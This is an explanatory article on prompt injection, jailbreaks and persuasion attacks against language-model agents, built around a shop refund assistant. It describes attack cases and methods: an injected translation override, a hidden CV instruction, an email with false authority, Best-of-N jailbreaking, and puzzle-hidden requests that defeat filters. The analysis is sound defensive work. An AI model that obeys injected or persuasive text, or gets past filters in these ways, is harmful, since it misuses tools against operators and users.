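# Persuasion attacks on non-deterministic AI systems

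## What persuasion attacks on AI software are

A persuasion attack on an AI system is an attempt to get the system to do something it should refuse, using tactics that sway people, such as false authority, urgency or small prior commitments. These systems run on language models, which produce text by repeatedly choosing the next token (a word or part of one) from a probability distribution. Because chance affects the choice, the same input can give different outputs on different runs, a property called non-determinism. A message that fails once may therefore succeed the next time. Companies now use language models in support desks, email assistants and web browsers, so anyone who can write a message can try to persuade the software.

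Security engineers argue that software has a larger attack surface when it is both open to argument and non-deterministic. An attack surface is all the points and inputs through which an attacker can affect the software.

### How an application builds its prompt

An online shop might use a language model to answer its customers. The shop's developer writes standing instructions, called the system prompt, that tell the model to be polite, refund any order that arrived late or damaged, and pass everything else to a member of staff. When a customer writes that her lamp arrived broken, ordinary code joins the system prompt, her message, the earlier part of the conversation and the order record from the shop's database into a single text, called the prompt. The model receives the prompt as one sequence of tokens and continues it.

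The shop's rules and the customer's words reach the model through the same channel, with no enforced boundary between them. Developers can label the parts, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, trains models to rank instructions by how much to trust their source. But a model learns that ranking from examples and can still get a case wrong.

A model that can only write is of limited use to the shop, so the developer gives it tools, such as ones that look up an order, open attachments and issue a refund. When the model writes a request for a tool in an agreed format, ordinary code carries out the request and adds the result to the text. The model then continues from there, perhaps by requesting another tool. A language model connected to tools in this way is called an agent. The worst the shop's assistant could do before was write something foolish, but now it can move money. It also reads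 text from more people, since an attachment or a courier's delivery note may contain words that neither the shop nor the customer wrote.

The refund desk example comes from OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), which compares an agent to a human support worker who can give out gift cards and refunds. The employer must trust the worker to give them out for the right reasons, even though some customers lie or make threats. In OpenAI's terms, an attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. At the refund desk, the customer's message is a source and the refund tool is a sink.

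### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and persuasion attacks

A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to break the rules its developer trained or instructed it to follow. In a harmless example, a user asks a model trained not to swear to play a pirate's parrot, and it swears in that role. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) sorts manual jailbreak methods into two groups in its catalogue of attacks. Some, like the parrot request, create a conflict between following the user's instructions and following the safety rules. Others put the request in a form that the model can interpret but its safety training did not cover, such as a cipher or a less common language.

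Prompt injection is untrusted text that makes a model depart from the instructions of the application or its user. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the name on 12 September 2022. The day before, Riley Goodside had posted experiments in which he told GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to translate English text into French. The text was itself an order to ignore that instruction and return a silly phrase. GPT-3 returned the phrase, even when Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks. Willison took the name from SQL injection, an attack in which a visitor types a database command into a form field and unsafe code pastes it into a query. Wikipedia credits Jonathan Cefalu of the firm Preamble with reporting the flaw to OpenAI earlier, in May 2022, as "command injection".

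Goodside's trick is a direct prompt injection, because the user supplies the hostile text. Within days, people were doing the same to a recruitment startup's Twitter bot, which used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work. They got it to recite its own instructions.

An injection is indirect when it arrives in content the model reads, such as an email. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. David C gives a mild example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate, who has no direct access to the recruiter's system, has hidden a line in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview.

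Greshake and colleagues list several ways to deliver such text. An attacker can leave it on a web page for a search to fetch, email it to someone whose assistant reads the inbox, or put it in a snippet that people copy and paste into a chatbot. He can also plant a short injection that tells the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere. In their tests, describing the goal was sometimes enough for the model to pursue it without step-by-step instructions.

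One harmless persuasion attack targets a model that declines to insult its user. The user first asks for a gentle tease, gets one, and then asks for the insult, reasoning that the model has already agreed to something similar.

"Persuasion attack" describes an attack's method, while "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" describe whose rules are broken and how the text reaches the system, so more than one term can apply to the same attack. In 2025, outside researchers reported to OpenAI an email that worked against ChatGPT. It reads like a colleague's follow-up on a restructuring, with a few routine action items, and then says the assistant has full authorization to submit an employee's name and address to a compliance system. The email is an indirect prompt injection because it arrives through the inbox, and it is also a persuasion attack because it falsely claims authority. In OpenAI's experience,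 the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble this one.

| Attack | Attacker | Who usually bears the harm | At the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | The developer whose rules fail, and anyone the output hurts | A customer uses a role-play to get abuse out of the assistant |
| Direct prompt injection | The user | The operator of the application | A customer's message displaces the shop's refund rules |
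| Indirect prompt injection | A third party who controls something the model reads | Often the user, sometimes the operator | Text in a product review makes the assistant mislead the next customer |
| Persuasion attack | Either a user or a third party | Depends on the route | A customer invents a manager's approval for a refund |

People don't always use these terms as the table defines them. Willison (2024) complained that people keep writing "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. His test, recorded in the blog note *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, is whether an application joins trusted and untrusted text; if it doesn't, there is no prompt injection. But the security firm Pillar Security points out that OWASP and MITRE ATLAS, two widely used catalogues of security threats, both classify jailbreaking as prompt injection, and NIST groups jailbreaks and direct injections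 as direct prompting attacks. In the refund example there is almost no distinction, because a customer who talks the assistant into refunding an undamaged lamp has broken a rule the developer gave the model, using untrusted text that the shop's code joined to trusted text. The difference between direct and indirect injection matters more in practice because it determines who can attack. A direct attacker needs access to the assistant, while an indirect attacker only needs to write something that the assistant will later read.

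### Social engineering and the seven principles

Social engineering is the security term for attacks that get people to misuse their legitimate access. An attacker might call claiming to be from the IT department, or send a phishing email that appears to come from a bank. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as a type of social engineering "specific to conversational AI".

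The Decoder, a technology news site, calls OpenAI's comparison misleading, and Goodside's translation trick partly supports this criticism. The trick used neither flattery nor fear, and a human translator given the same sentence would simply have translated it. Some prompt injections therefore exploit a confusion that people don't have. The comparison fits best when the attacker gives the model reasons, as the restructuring email does.

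The usual list of such reasons comes from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who named seven principles of influence. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, a study with Cialdini among its authors, define them roughly as follows:

- **Authority:** people defer to requests that experts or officials appear to back.
- **Commitment:** people who have taken a position try to act consistently with it, and so agree to related requests.
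- **Liking:** people prefer to help those they like, and praise or similarity makes for liking.
- **Reciprocity:** people feel obliged to return a favour.
- **Scarcity:** people put a higher value on things that seem rare or about to run out.
- **Social proof:** people judge what is appropriate by what others like them do.
- **Unity:** people cooperate more readily with those who share an identity with them, such as family.

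Persuasion attacks take no technical skill. A customer who wants money for an undamaged lamp might claim to be the shop's regional manager, first get the assistant to agree that the delivery was a little slow, or mention that a neighbour got a refund for the same lamp last week.

### The argument in premises

The engineers' argument rests on five premises:

1. Natural language lets an attacker rephrase a request in an unlimited number of ways.
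2. Language models respond to persuasion.
3. Their output varies between runs.
4. Nobody can fully specify their intended behaviour. (A specification is a statement of what a program must do for every permitted input, against which someone can check it.)
5. They now hold permissions, for example to read mail, spend money or change records.

The conclusion is that passing a finite test gives weaker assurance for such a system than it does for ordinary software.

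Premise 1 alone would be a small problem. A login form also accepts an endless variety of strings, but a developer can secure it with one rule, which is to treat whatever arrives as a name and never as a command. Under premise 4, the developer has no rule of that kind. Premise 2 narrows the attacker's search through the possible inputs. Premise 3 makes a single test result unreliable, since the system may handle an input correctly on Monday and mishandle it on Tuesday. Premise 5 affects how much harm a failure does, but not how likely it is. At the shop, it determines whether a failure leads to a rude reply or a payment. Ordinary software also fails after passing its tests, so the claim to examine is only that passing is weaker evidence of safety here.

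Premise 1 is close to a plain fact about language, and the evidence bearing on it comes from defences that try to get round it. David C warns against filters that block known bad phrases, because there are "infinite ways to rephrase an attack". In *Prompt injection*, a series of posts begun in 2022, Willison (2025) describes a training course that recommended putting special marks around the user's text so that the model would treat it as material to summarize. He defeated this defence without touching the marks, by writing his text as though the summary already existed and then asking for a poem about a panda.

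Testing premise 2 requires controlled experiments that compare the same request with and without persuasion. Meincke and colleagues ran 126,000 such conversations with three recent models, asking for help in making regulated substances. The models complied, at least in part, with 35.3% of the neutral requests and 51.3% of the matched requests that used one of the seven principles. This difference supports the premise fairly directly. But about a third of the requests succeeded without persuasion, although the researchers had picked substances on which the models wavered.

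The evidence for premise 3 comes from repeating one input many times and counting how often the attack succeeds, and from calculating the chance of success over repeated attempts. The restructuring email, for example, succeeded in 50% of tests with one fixed request from the user, so a tester who tried it once had an even chance of reporting the system safe.

Premise 4 has to be judged by theory and by the documents in which developers say what they want. OpenAI says its Model Spec, a public statement of how its models should behave, covers instructions that leave things open, especially for agents, which it expects to fill in details on their own. The shop's rule also leaves things open, because "damaged" might or might not include a scratch on the underside of the lamp. The shop uses a language model so that no one has to settle every such case beforehand.

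Product descriptions, incident reports and field data bear on premise 5. In December 2025, two months after launching its Atlas browser, OpenAI wrote that the browser's agent mode "expands the security threat surface" (Fortune, 2025). David C suggests estimating the exposure by assuming the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the tools. For the refund assistant, that means assuming a stranger could issue refunds.

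The conclusion needs evidence from people who try to break systems that have already passed a test. NIST says that current evaluations may underestimate the vulnerabilities open to attackers with "more time, resourcing, or luck", and an attacker can get lucky with a non-deterministic system by trying again. Willison goes further in a November 2025 post about a study of twelve published defences. He takes the study's main point to be that fixed example attacks are almost useless for evaluating defences. His verdict concerns defences against attackers who keep adjusting their attempts, so it applies to the shop only if someone thinks a refund is worth that effort.

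## Why a language model has no complete specification

### Database queries and next tokens

SQL injection, the database attack that prompt injection is named after, can be prevented with parameterized queries. If the lamp shop's website has a box for order numbers, the developer sends the database a command with a blank for the number, and the database interprets the command before the visitor's text fills the blank. If the visitor types a command to delete every record, the database searches for that text as an order number and finds no match.

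A parameterized query keeps the instructions a database engine carries out apart from the data it stores or compares, so nobody has to foresee what visitors will type. David C contrasts this with a language model, which only predicts the next token and uses the shop's rules and a customer's complaint in the same way to do so. Researchers have tried detecting injections, training models to rank instructions above data, and marking the data so that a model can recognize it. David C objects that all of these impose a distinction on a technology that doesn't contain it. SQL injection had a cure, but by his account the attacks still peaked around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described, and became rare only once safer defaults had spread.

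Experiments mostly support him. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) introduced the first quantitative measure of this separation and found no dedicated mechanism for it in any of nine leading models. Neither rewording the prompts nor further training produced a model that separated the two reliably and was still useful. Those models are old, but *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that more recent ones still identify the speaker mostly by how a text sounds, even when the text is labeled as coming from a different source.

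*ASIDE* (2025) describes one way to build in the distinction between instructions and data. Language models turn each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and a word normally gets the same embedding in the shop's rules as in a customer's message. ASIDE rotates the embeddings of the data, so "refund" gets a different embedding in a complaint than in a rule. Models with this change scored better at separating instructions from data, even without safety training. They still fail in some cases, unlike a parameterized query, but the result suggests that the distinction is missing because of how current models are designed and that other designs could do better.

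Even if instructions and data were perfectly separated, an agent would sometimes have to follow instructions in its data, which a database never has to do. If the shop tells its assistant to claim compensation from the courier for a broken lamp, the assistant has to read the courier's claims page and follow the steps on it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and three American universities, among others, compares this to a web page that loads code from other sites. A browser can identify the address each script came from and restrict what the script does. The source of an agent's instructions is hard to establish, and the methods for limiting an instruction's authority work only some of the time. So somebody still has to state which instructions in the data the assistant should follow, and when.

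### The confused deputy

David C suggests dropping the comparison with code injection and using an older idea from computer security, the confused deputy. A deputy is a program that acts for other people and has permissions they lack. For example, an office program might save reports for anyone who asks and also keep a file of charges that only the program may change. If a clerk asks it to save her report and gives the name of the charges file, the program overwrites the charges with her report, even though she had no permission to change that file. The usual fix is to make the program check the clerk's permissions, instead of its own, before it opens a file.

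The shop's assistant is a deputy too, since it can issue refunds and customers can't. David C argues that engineers can mitigate the classical flaw, whereas language models are "inherently confusable". The repair to the office program doesn't carry over to the assistant. The office program can check a table to see whether a person may write to a file. No customer has permission to issue a refund, so the same check at the shop would block all of them. The shop uses the assistant to decide which customers should get a refund, and it has to decide mostly from what they write.

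David C hedges his claim that the risk can't be mitigated. He says he would "argue" it, and elsewhere that there is "a good chance" prompt injection will never be mitigated the way SQL injection was. The caution is right, because the next-token argument establishes only that current models come with no guarantee. It gives no failure rate, and is consistent with an attacker being able to confuse a model in one conversation out of ten or one out of ten million. David C advises reducing the likelihood of an attack succeeding and the damage it could do, and considering not using a language model if the system can't tolerate the remaining risk.

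### What a test needs

A tester of ordinary software needs an input, an output, and a way to decide whether the output is right, which testers call an oracle. For code that calculates refunds, the oracle is arithmetic. A £40 lamp less a 10% handling charge gives a refund of £36, and any other answer is a bug. The oracle comes from the specification, so a tester can keep inventing new cases and still know what each one should produce.

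*Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) divides a specification into two parts. A statement specification describes what a task should accomplish, and a solution specification describes how to check the result. The equation x³ − x = 0 has both, since anyone can check a proposed answer by substituting it for x. A question about the world's longest river has a clear statement specification, but a person who has to ask may not be able to check the answer, because they may not know that "the Mississippi" is wrong. A request for a poem in Shakespeare's style has neither, and the person asking might not recognize a good one until they read it.

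A developer might write "be helpful but do not leak data" in a system prompt. Suppose a customer then asks where her lamp is, and the courier's note shows that Mr Novak at number 12 signed for it. His name and address are personal data, but sharing them would be the most helpful reply. Most people would tell her, but would hesitate if the person asking couldn't give the order number. The words "helpful" and "leak" don't determine the right reply in either case, because it depends on who is asking, what they already know and what they mean to do with the answer. Much of that information never reaches the assistant.

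A tester could write down a verdict for each case, but she would be making up policy as she went, and she couldn't use those verdicts to decide the next one. She has no oracle, so somebody has to judge every reply.

Stoica and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary software often lacks a complete specification too. Engineers write complete formal specifications mainly where failure would be disastrous, as in chip design and reactor control. For text editors and even databases, they rely on tests of the common cases. The difference between ordinary software and a language model is therefore one of degree, but it is large, because ordinary programs often have rules that cover cases nobody listed. For example, a database's query optimizer rearranges a query to make it run faster and must never change the result, which a tester can check on any query. Some parts of an assistant's job allow such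 rules as well. After a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a car for $1, Stoica and colleagues suggested setting a minimum price, but nobody has a similar rule for the whole conversation.

The lack of a complete specification is a separate problem from randomness. A specification can be clear about a system that behaves randomly. Queueing theory, for example, describes queues where customers arrive by chance, and testers can check averages over many runs. If engineers made the shop's assistant give the same reply to the same message every time, the tester would still not know whether that reply was right.

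### Requirements nobody wrote down

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls a prompt underspecified when it omits something essential, allowing several valid but inconsistent behaviours. A developer might write a prompt for a travel assistant that sets the tone and forbids bookings but doesn't specify whether to mention visas.

To see how much this matters, the researchers wrote 60 plausible requirements, twenty each for explaining code, advising travellers and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of the twenty, and the researchers checked how well the models met both the stated and the unstated ones. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement in more than 98% of its answers. The models did best on format requirements, such as opening with a summary. For requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, the figure was 22.9%. After model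 updates, accuracy dropped by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the rate for stated ones.

Models followed each requirement less reliably as the list grew from one to nineteen, with performance falling by as much as 19%, so stating every requirement didn't solve the problem. The checking was also imperfect. Yang and colleagues used a language model to judge many of the answers, and its judgments matched people's 95.6% of the time in a sample.

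These requirements concerned quality rather than security, and the models (including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3) are well behind today's, which may handle longer lists. But many security rules are conditional. For example, "Check with a colleague if a customer mentions a manager's approval" applies to very few conversations, and a developer would probably think of it only after somebody had falsely claimed that approval.

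The rules that companies write for their own models are also incomplete. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports tests of twelve leading models on more than 300,000 scenarios that set one principle against another. In scenarios where the models disagreed strongly, violations of the written specification were 5 to 13 times as common. The study found contradictory principles, ambiguous wording, and too little detail to tell a good answer from a mediocre one.

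Models can still be partly tested against such documents. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method for turning the safety claims in developers' published documentation into test prompts, with variations on each. The method can only work for claims about behaviour that an outsider can observe, so it cannot check developers' claims about training procedures and internal safeguards. It is still unclear what share of the published claims an outsider could test.

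Agents are harder to specify because their tasks change. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* contrasts them with Android apps. An Android app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. An agent gets its task from the user in a sentence or two, and the system has to infer from this request which files and tools to allow. Even if that policy is enforced perfectly, checking that it matches what the user meant remains an open research problem.

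### Four impossibility results

Several groups have tried to prove that these gaps cannot be closed. Each proof depends on assumptions that matter to anyone applying the result to a product.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two text generators:

$$P = \alpha P_{-} + (1-\alpha) P_{+}$$

$P_{-}$ behaves badly, $P_{+}$ behaves well, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad one before anybody types anything. Safety training can make $\alpha$ tiny. But a prompt shifts the weights, because text that $P_{-}$ would be much likelier to produce than $P_{+}$ counts as evidence that $P_{-}$ is doing the writing. If each sentence multiplies the odds in favour of $P_{-}$ by $e^{\beta}$ on average, the odds grow exponentially with the length of the prompt. Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 (very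 bad) to +1 (very good) and prove that a prompt of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

sentences can bring the model's average score to within $\epsilon$ of the bad generator's ceiling, the best score it ever gets.

For Meta's Llama models, they estimated $\log(1/\alpha)$ at 18 to 30 and $\beta$ at 5 to 20. With values of 18 and 6, the bad generator starts with odds of about one in 66 million, each sentence from the attacker multiplies those odds by about 400, and three sentences make them even. If a developer has the model write 100 answers and keeps the best, that adds $\log 100$ to the bracket, which the attacker can offset with less than one extra sentence. Conversation helps the defender more, because each refusal by the model counts as evidence for the good generator and the attacker has to write more to outweigh it.

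Wolf and colleagues present the result as covering any behaviour to which the model gives non-zero probability, but the proof also requires the bad generator to stay bad whatever the prompt and to remain distinguishable from the good one however long the text gets. To construct the prompt, the attacker must also sample text from the bad generator, which nobody knows how to extract from a real model. The researchers instead sampled from a copy of Llama 2 that they had trained to misbehave, and a few sentences from it made the ordinary model misbehave too.

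This gives the shop reason to doubt that training alone can rule out a behaviour. It doesn't tell a customer which sentences would produce that behaviour, and it doesn't affect a refund limit that other code enforces. Wolf and colleagues hoped that steering a model's internal states as it runs might avoid the problem. Defences that work on internal representations have since appeared, but the best-known of them, circuit breakers, failed against 54.2% of attacks in one set of multi-turn tests, according to *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026).

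A developer might instead put a censor after the model to catch whatever gets through. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) give two arguments that no such censor can be perfect. The first uses Rice's theorem. If some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property concerns what programs do, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it has that property. Language models write programs, so no censor can correctly sort everything they might write into harmful and harmless. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply, because real computers have limited memory and real outputs have limited length. A censor could also block whatever it can't analyse, but it would then block harmless programs too.

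Glukhov and colleagues' second argument does cover outputs of limited length. Suppose a user can have the model put its answer into any reversible code, and the censor sees the encoded answer but doesn't know the code. Any innocent-looking answer could then stand for a forbidden one under some code, so the censor has to block everything or nothing. This assumes that the model can apply any code correctly and that the censor doesn't see the user's message, which might contain the code. They don't prove an equivalent result for a censor that reads the input, though they expect that censor's job to be very hard too.

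A developer can avoid this problem by allowing only replies from an approved list, but that makes the model far less useful. The shop, however, worries mostly about wrong payments, and ordinary code can check the amount in a payment request. Glukhov and colleagues concluded that censorship should be treated as a security problem, with access controls and user monitoring. Three years later, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes a similar argument, treating the model as an untrusted component whose actions other software must check.

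*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that run faster than the model they protect. Using a faster filter makes sense because one as powerful as the model would itself need a filter. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but can't be solved without a set amount of computation. If an attacker hides a harmful request inside such a puzzle, a fast filter can't tell it from an innocent prompt, but the slower model can solve the puzzle and comply. Assuming that such puzzles exist, the paper shows that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there are a model and a source of harmful prompts for it that together defeat every filter significantly faster than the model.

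The theorem proves only that there is some model a small filter can't protect, so it may not apply to the model in a given product. Ball and colleagues design the model for the proof and admit that its behaviour may look contrived, but they point out that in 2016 a thief used a seemingly academic weakness in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain to take more than $60 million. They prove a similar result for filters that check a model's answers. It holds even for filters with more computing time than the model, but there they choose the standard of harm as well as the model. A vendor therefore can't honestly promise that a small filter will protect every model. How often a given filter misses a customer's false story about a lamp has to be measured, since such stories don't contain the cryptographic puzzles used in the proof. The theorem also doesn't cover filters that can inspect the model's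 internal workings.

Pant and colleagues, three independent researchers, come closest to proving David C's argument about next tokens. They want a model's decisions to refuse a request or call a tool to depend on what untrusted text means, and never on irrelevant details of how somebody encoded it. Their first step concerns telling trusted text from untrusted text by its representation inside the model. With equal amounts of each, the best possible classifier has an error rate of

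$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of representations and 1 if the distributions don't overlap at all. Any overlap means some errors. They add that training on finitely many examples can't guarantee the same behaviour across infinitely many encodings, and conclude that no defence inside the shared pipeline can be perfect.

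They assume the overlap in the model's deeper layers rather than proving it, and a small overlap would mean few errors. For example, a total variation distance of 0.98 gives an error rate of 1%. They also exclude systems that process trusted and untrusted text separately, and systems where outside software decides which tools to run. Most importantly for persuasion, their standard allows decisions to depend on meaning. A customer who invents a manager's approval changes what her message means, so a model could meet the standard perfectly and still pay her.

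### The comparison with social engineering

Lies like hers are the main reason for comparing prompt injection with social engineering. In its March 2026 post, OpenAI says that early attacks could be as simple as inserting instructions for AI agents into a Wikipedia article. As models got better at ignoring such instructions, attackers turned to deceptions like the restructuring email. AI firewalls, which sort incoming text into malicious and ordinary, don't usually catch these, because they would have to detect a lie, often without the facts that would expose it. A filter can't check whether a lamp is really broken, for example. OpenAI concludes that companies should expect some lies to succeed and place the same controls on an agent as they would on a person in the same job.

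The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* had criticized the comparison three months earlier, after OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams on the web, would probably never be fully solved. The article argues that scams exploit human inattention, trust and haste, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in how language models work. It also argues that people can learn to spot scams but only OpenAI can repair its models, and that the comparison makes the models' failures sound like an acceptable fact of life.

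The complaint about causes applies to attacks like Goodside's translation trick, which a perfect separation of data from instructions would stop. That separation wouldn't stop the customer who invented an approval, because the assistant is supposed to take her message into account. The comparison therefore holds in her case.

The Decoder has a point about responsibility, since OpenAI was advising users of its Atlas browser to stay logged out where possible, check confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad instructions. The March post places more of the responsibility on whoever builds the system. Shops don't rely only on educating their staff either, but also limit what one clerk can pay out.

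In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), an essay in *IEEE Spectrum*, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan imagine a drive-through customer who orders a burger and demands the contents of the cash drawer. No worker would hand over the money. Schneier and Raghavan explain that people have instincts about what is normal, memories of who has cheated them and training in procedures, and that they weigh a request against who is making it and what the job allows. People also stop and ask the boss when something feels off, which Schneier and Raghavan call an interruption reflex. Language models, in their account, reduce all this context to similarity between texts, and their training favours giving an answer over admitting ignorance.

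People's defences fail too. Schneier and Raghavan recall a man who phoned fast-food restaurants in the 1990s and 2000s, pretended to be a police officer and talked managers into strip-searching their employees. They still consider current models "far more gullible than people". That may be true, but they support it only with anecdotes. Establishing it would require testing people and models on the same deceptions.

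Schneier and Raghavan call prompt injection unsolvable, but a little later they write that nobody knows whether a model with a single channel for trusted and untrusted text could be immune. The second position fits the evidence better, because the impossibility proofs assume so much. Some of the weaknesses look repairable either way. Schneier and Raghavan blame training choices for overconfidence and eagerness to please, and engineering for the missing interruption reflex. OpenAI reports that, after an update in December 2025, its browser agent stops and asks the user what to do when it meets one malicious email that used to fool it.

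The comparison with people also weakens the engineers' argument in one respect, because a human clerk has no complete specification either. No shop tests her on every lie she might hear, yet shops trust her with refunds, so the lack of a specification can't be enough to make the assistant unsafe. The clerk also has other safeguards. She can call the manager whose approval a customer claims to have, and she will remember a man who tried the same story yesterday. Unless the shop has built in a record of past attempts, the assistant starts each conversation afresh, so the man can repeat his story as often as he likes.

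## How random output changes the odds of an attack

The man who tells the shop's assistant the same false story every day may eventually get his refund if its replies vary, even if each attempt is more likely to fail than succeed. If the assistant always gave him the same reply, repeating the story would gain him nothing.

### Sampling and temperature

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a program called the decoder uses the scores to choose one. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, illustrate this with a refund agent that has only four possible next tokens, one for each thing it might do. It can look up the order, pass the case to a person, ask a question or deny the request, and these have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The decoder converts the scores into probabilities:

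$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice. A low temperature widens the gaps between the scores, so the top token gets nearly all the probability, while a high temperature narrows those gaps.

| Temperature | Look up the order | Pass to a person | Ask a question | Deny the request |
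|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

Next, the decoder draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, it chooses the lookup if the number is below 0.637, the handover to a person if it is between 0.637 and 0.839, and so on. It adds the chosen token to the text, and the model scores the whole vocabulary again for the next one. An unlikely draw near the start can change everything that follows. The result may be a differently worded answer from a chatbot, or a different tool request from an agent, which can lead to a different decision about a refund.

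Developers can also have the decoder discard unlikely tokens before it draws. For example, it might keep only the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%, which at a temperature of 1 would rule out the denial. Without such a cut-off, every token keeps some probability, so the model could in principle produce any reply, though the chance may be extremely small.

### Variation at temperature zero

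As the temperature approaches zero, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring token. At exactly zero, software usually picks that token every time, a method called greedy decoding. Greedy decoding uses no random numbers, so the same prompt should always get the same reply, but in practice it often doesn't.

Rounding is part of the reason. Computers store the scores as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. With three digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240.

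*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, shows that the order changes because servers process several users' requests together, in batches, and the software splits up the additions differently for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other people's traffic can change the last digits of the scores for one customer's message. If the top two tokens are nearly tied, that is enough to swap them. A common explanation is that graphics chips run many calculations in parallel and add up the results in whatever order they finish. This is mostly wrong, because a chip that repeats the same multiplication gets exactly the same answer, and a model's calculations rarely depend on which part finishes first.

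The lab asked Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City. When the lab switched to software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses matched.

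*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 conference paper, found that changing the number or version of the graphics chips running a model also changes its responses. The effect was largest for reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, so a small early difference can change the rest of the reasoning.

The output of commercial services varies too. For *The Great Pretender*, Qualcomm researchers Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless questions, ten times each, to two of Anthropic's models at temperature zero. The answers were identical 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

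However, a model can change its wording without changing its decision. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent each harmful request to small open models five times at temperature zero. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical replies to 73.4% of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B to only 17.6%. But when a judge model sorted Llama's replies into refusals, partial answers and full answers, a single reply matched the majority category of its five 98.7% of the time. For Llama, rounding changed the wording of a refusal far more often than it turned a refusal into help, so an attacker would gain little from it.

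An agent also has sources of variation outside the model. Hydari and Iqbal's list includes retrieved documents, live databases, time-outs and the clock. If a refund agent retrieves the returns policy in one run but not in another, the model receives different prompts even though the customer sent the same message.

### Chance and wording

A model can be sensitive to wording without being random. Suppose a deterministic assistant always refuses a refund when the customer writes "my lamp is broken" and always grants one when she writes "my lamp arrived broken". A customer who tries both messages gets the refund. Conversely, a random assistant might grant the refund one time in ten for either message.

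Meincke and colleagues measured the effect of wording by comparing matched requests with and without persuasion. To measure the effect of chance, researchers have to send a request repeatedly with identical wording.

The best-known attack by repetition combines random output with changes to the input. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, which Hughes, Price and colleagues published in December 2024, makes random changes to a request, such as odd capital letters and scrambled spelling, and keeps sending new versions until one works. With up to 10,000 versions per request, the method succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both leading models at the time. When one version fails and the next works, the reason could be the new spelling or the randomness in the model's output. A deterministic model could also refuse one version and answer another, because each version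 is a different input.

### The chance of at least one success

Suppose an attack has probability $p$ of succeeding on each attempt. It fails with probability $1-p$, and if the attempts are independent, it fails $k$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success, the any-of-k rate, is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If the chance $p$ that a single attempt succeeds is 1%, an attacker has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, 63% in 100 and 99.3% in 500. The first success takes 100 attempts on average. A better argument raises $p$, and if $p$ rises to 2%, the chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts rises to 87%.

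Independence between attempts is a reasonable assumption when the attacker sends the same text in fresh conversations to an unchanged model, because the decoder draws new random numbers each time. The assumption is poor within a single conversation because earlier refusals stay in the prompt, and in the proof by Wolf and colleagues each refusal makes the next attempt harder. But an attacker who learns from failed attempts can do better than the formula predicts.

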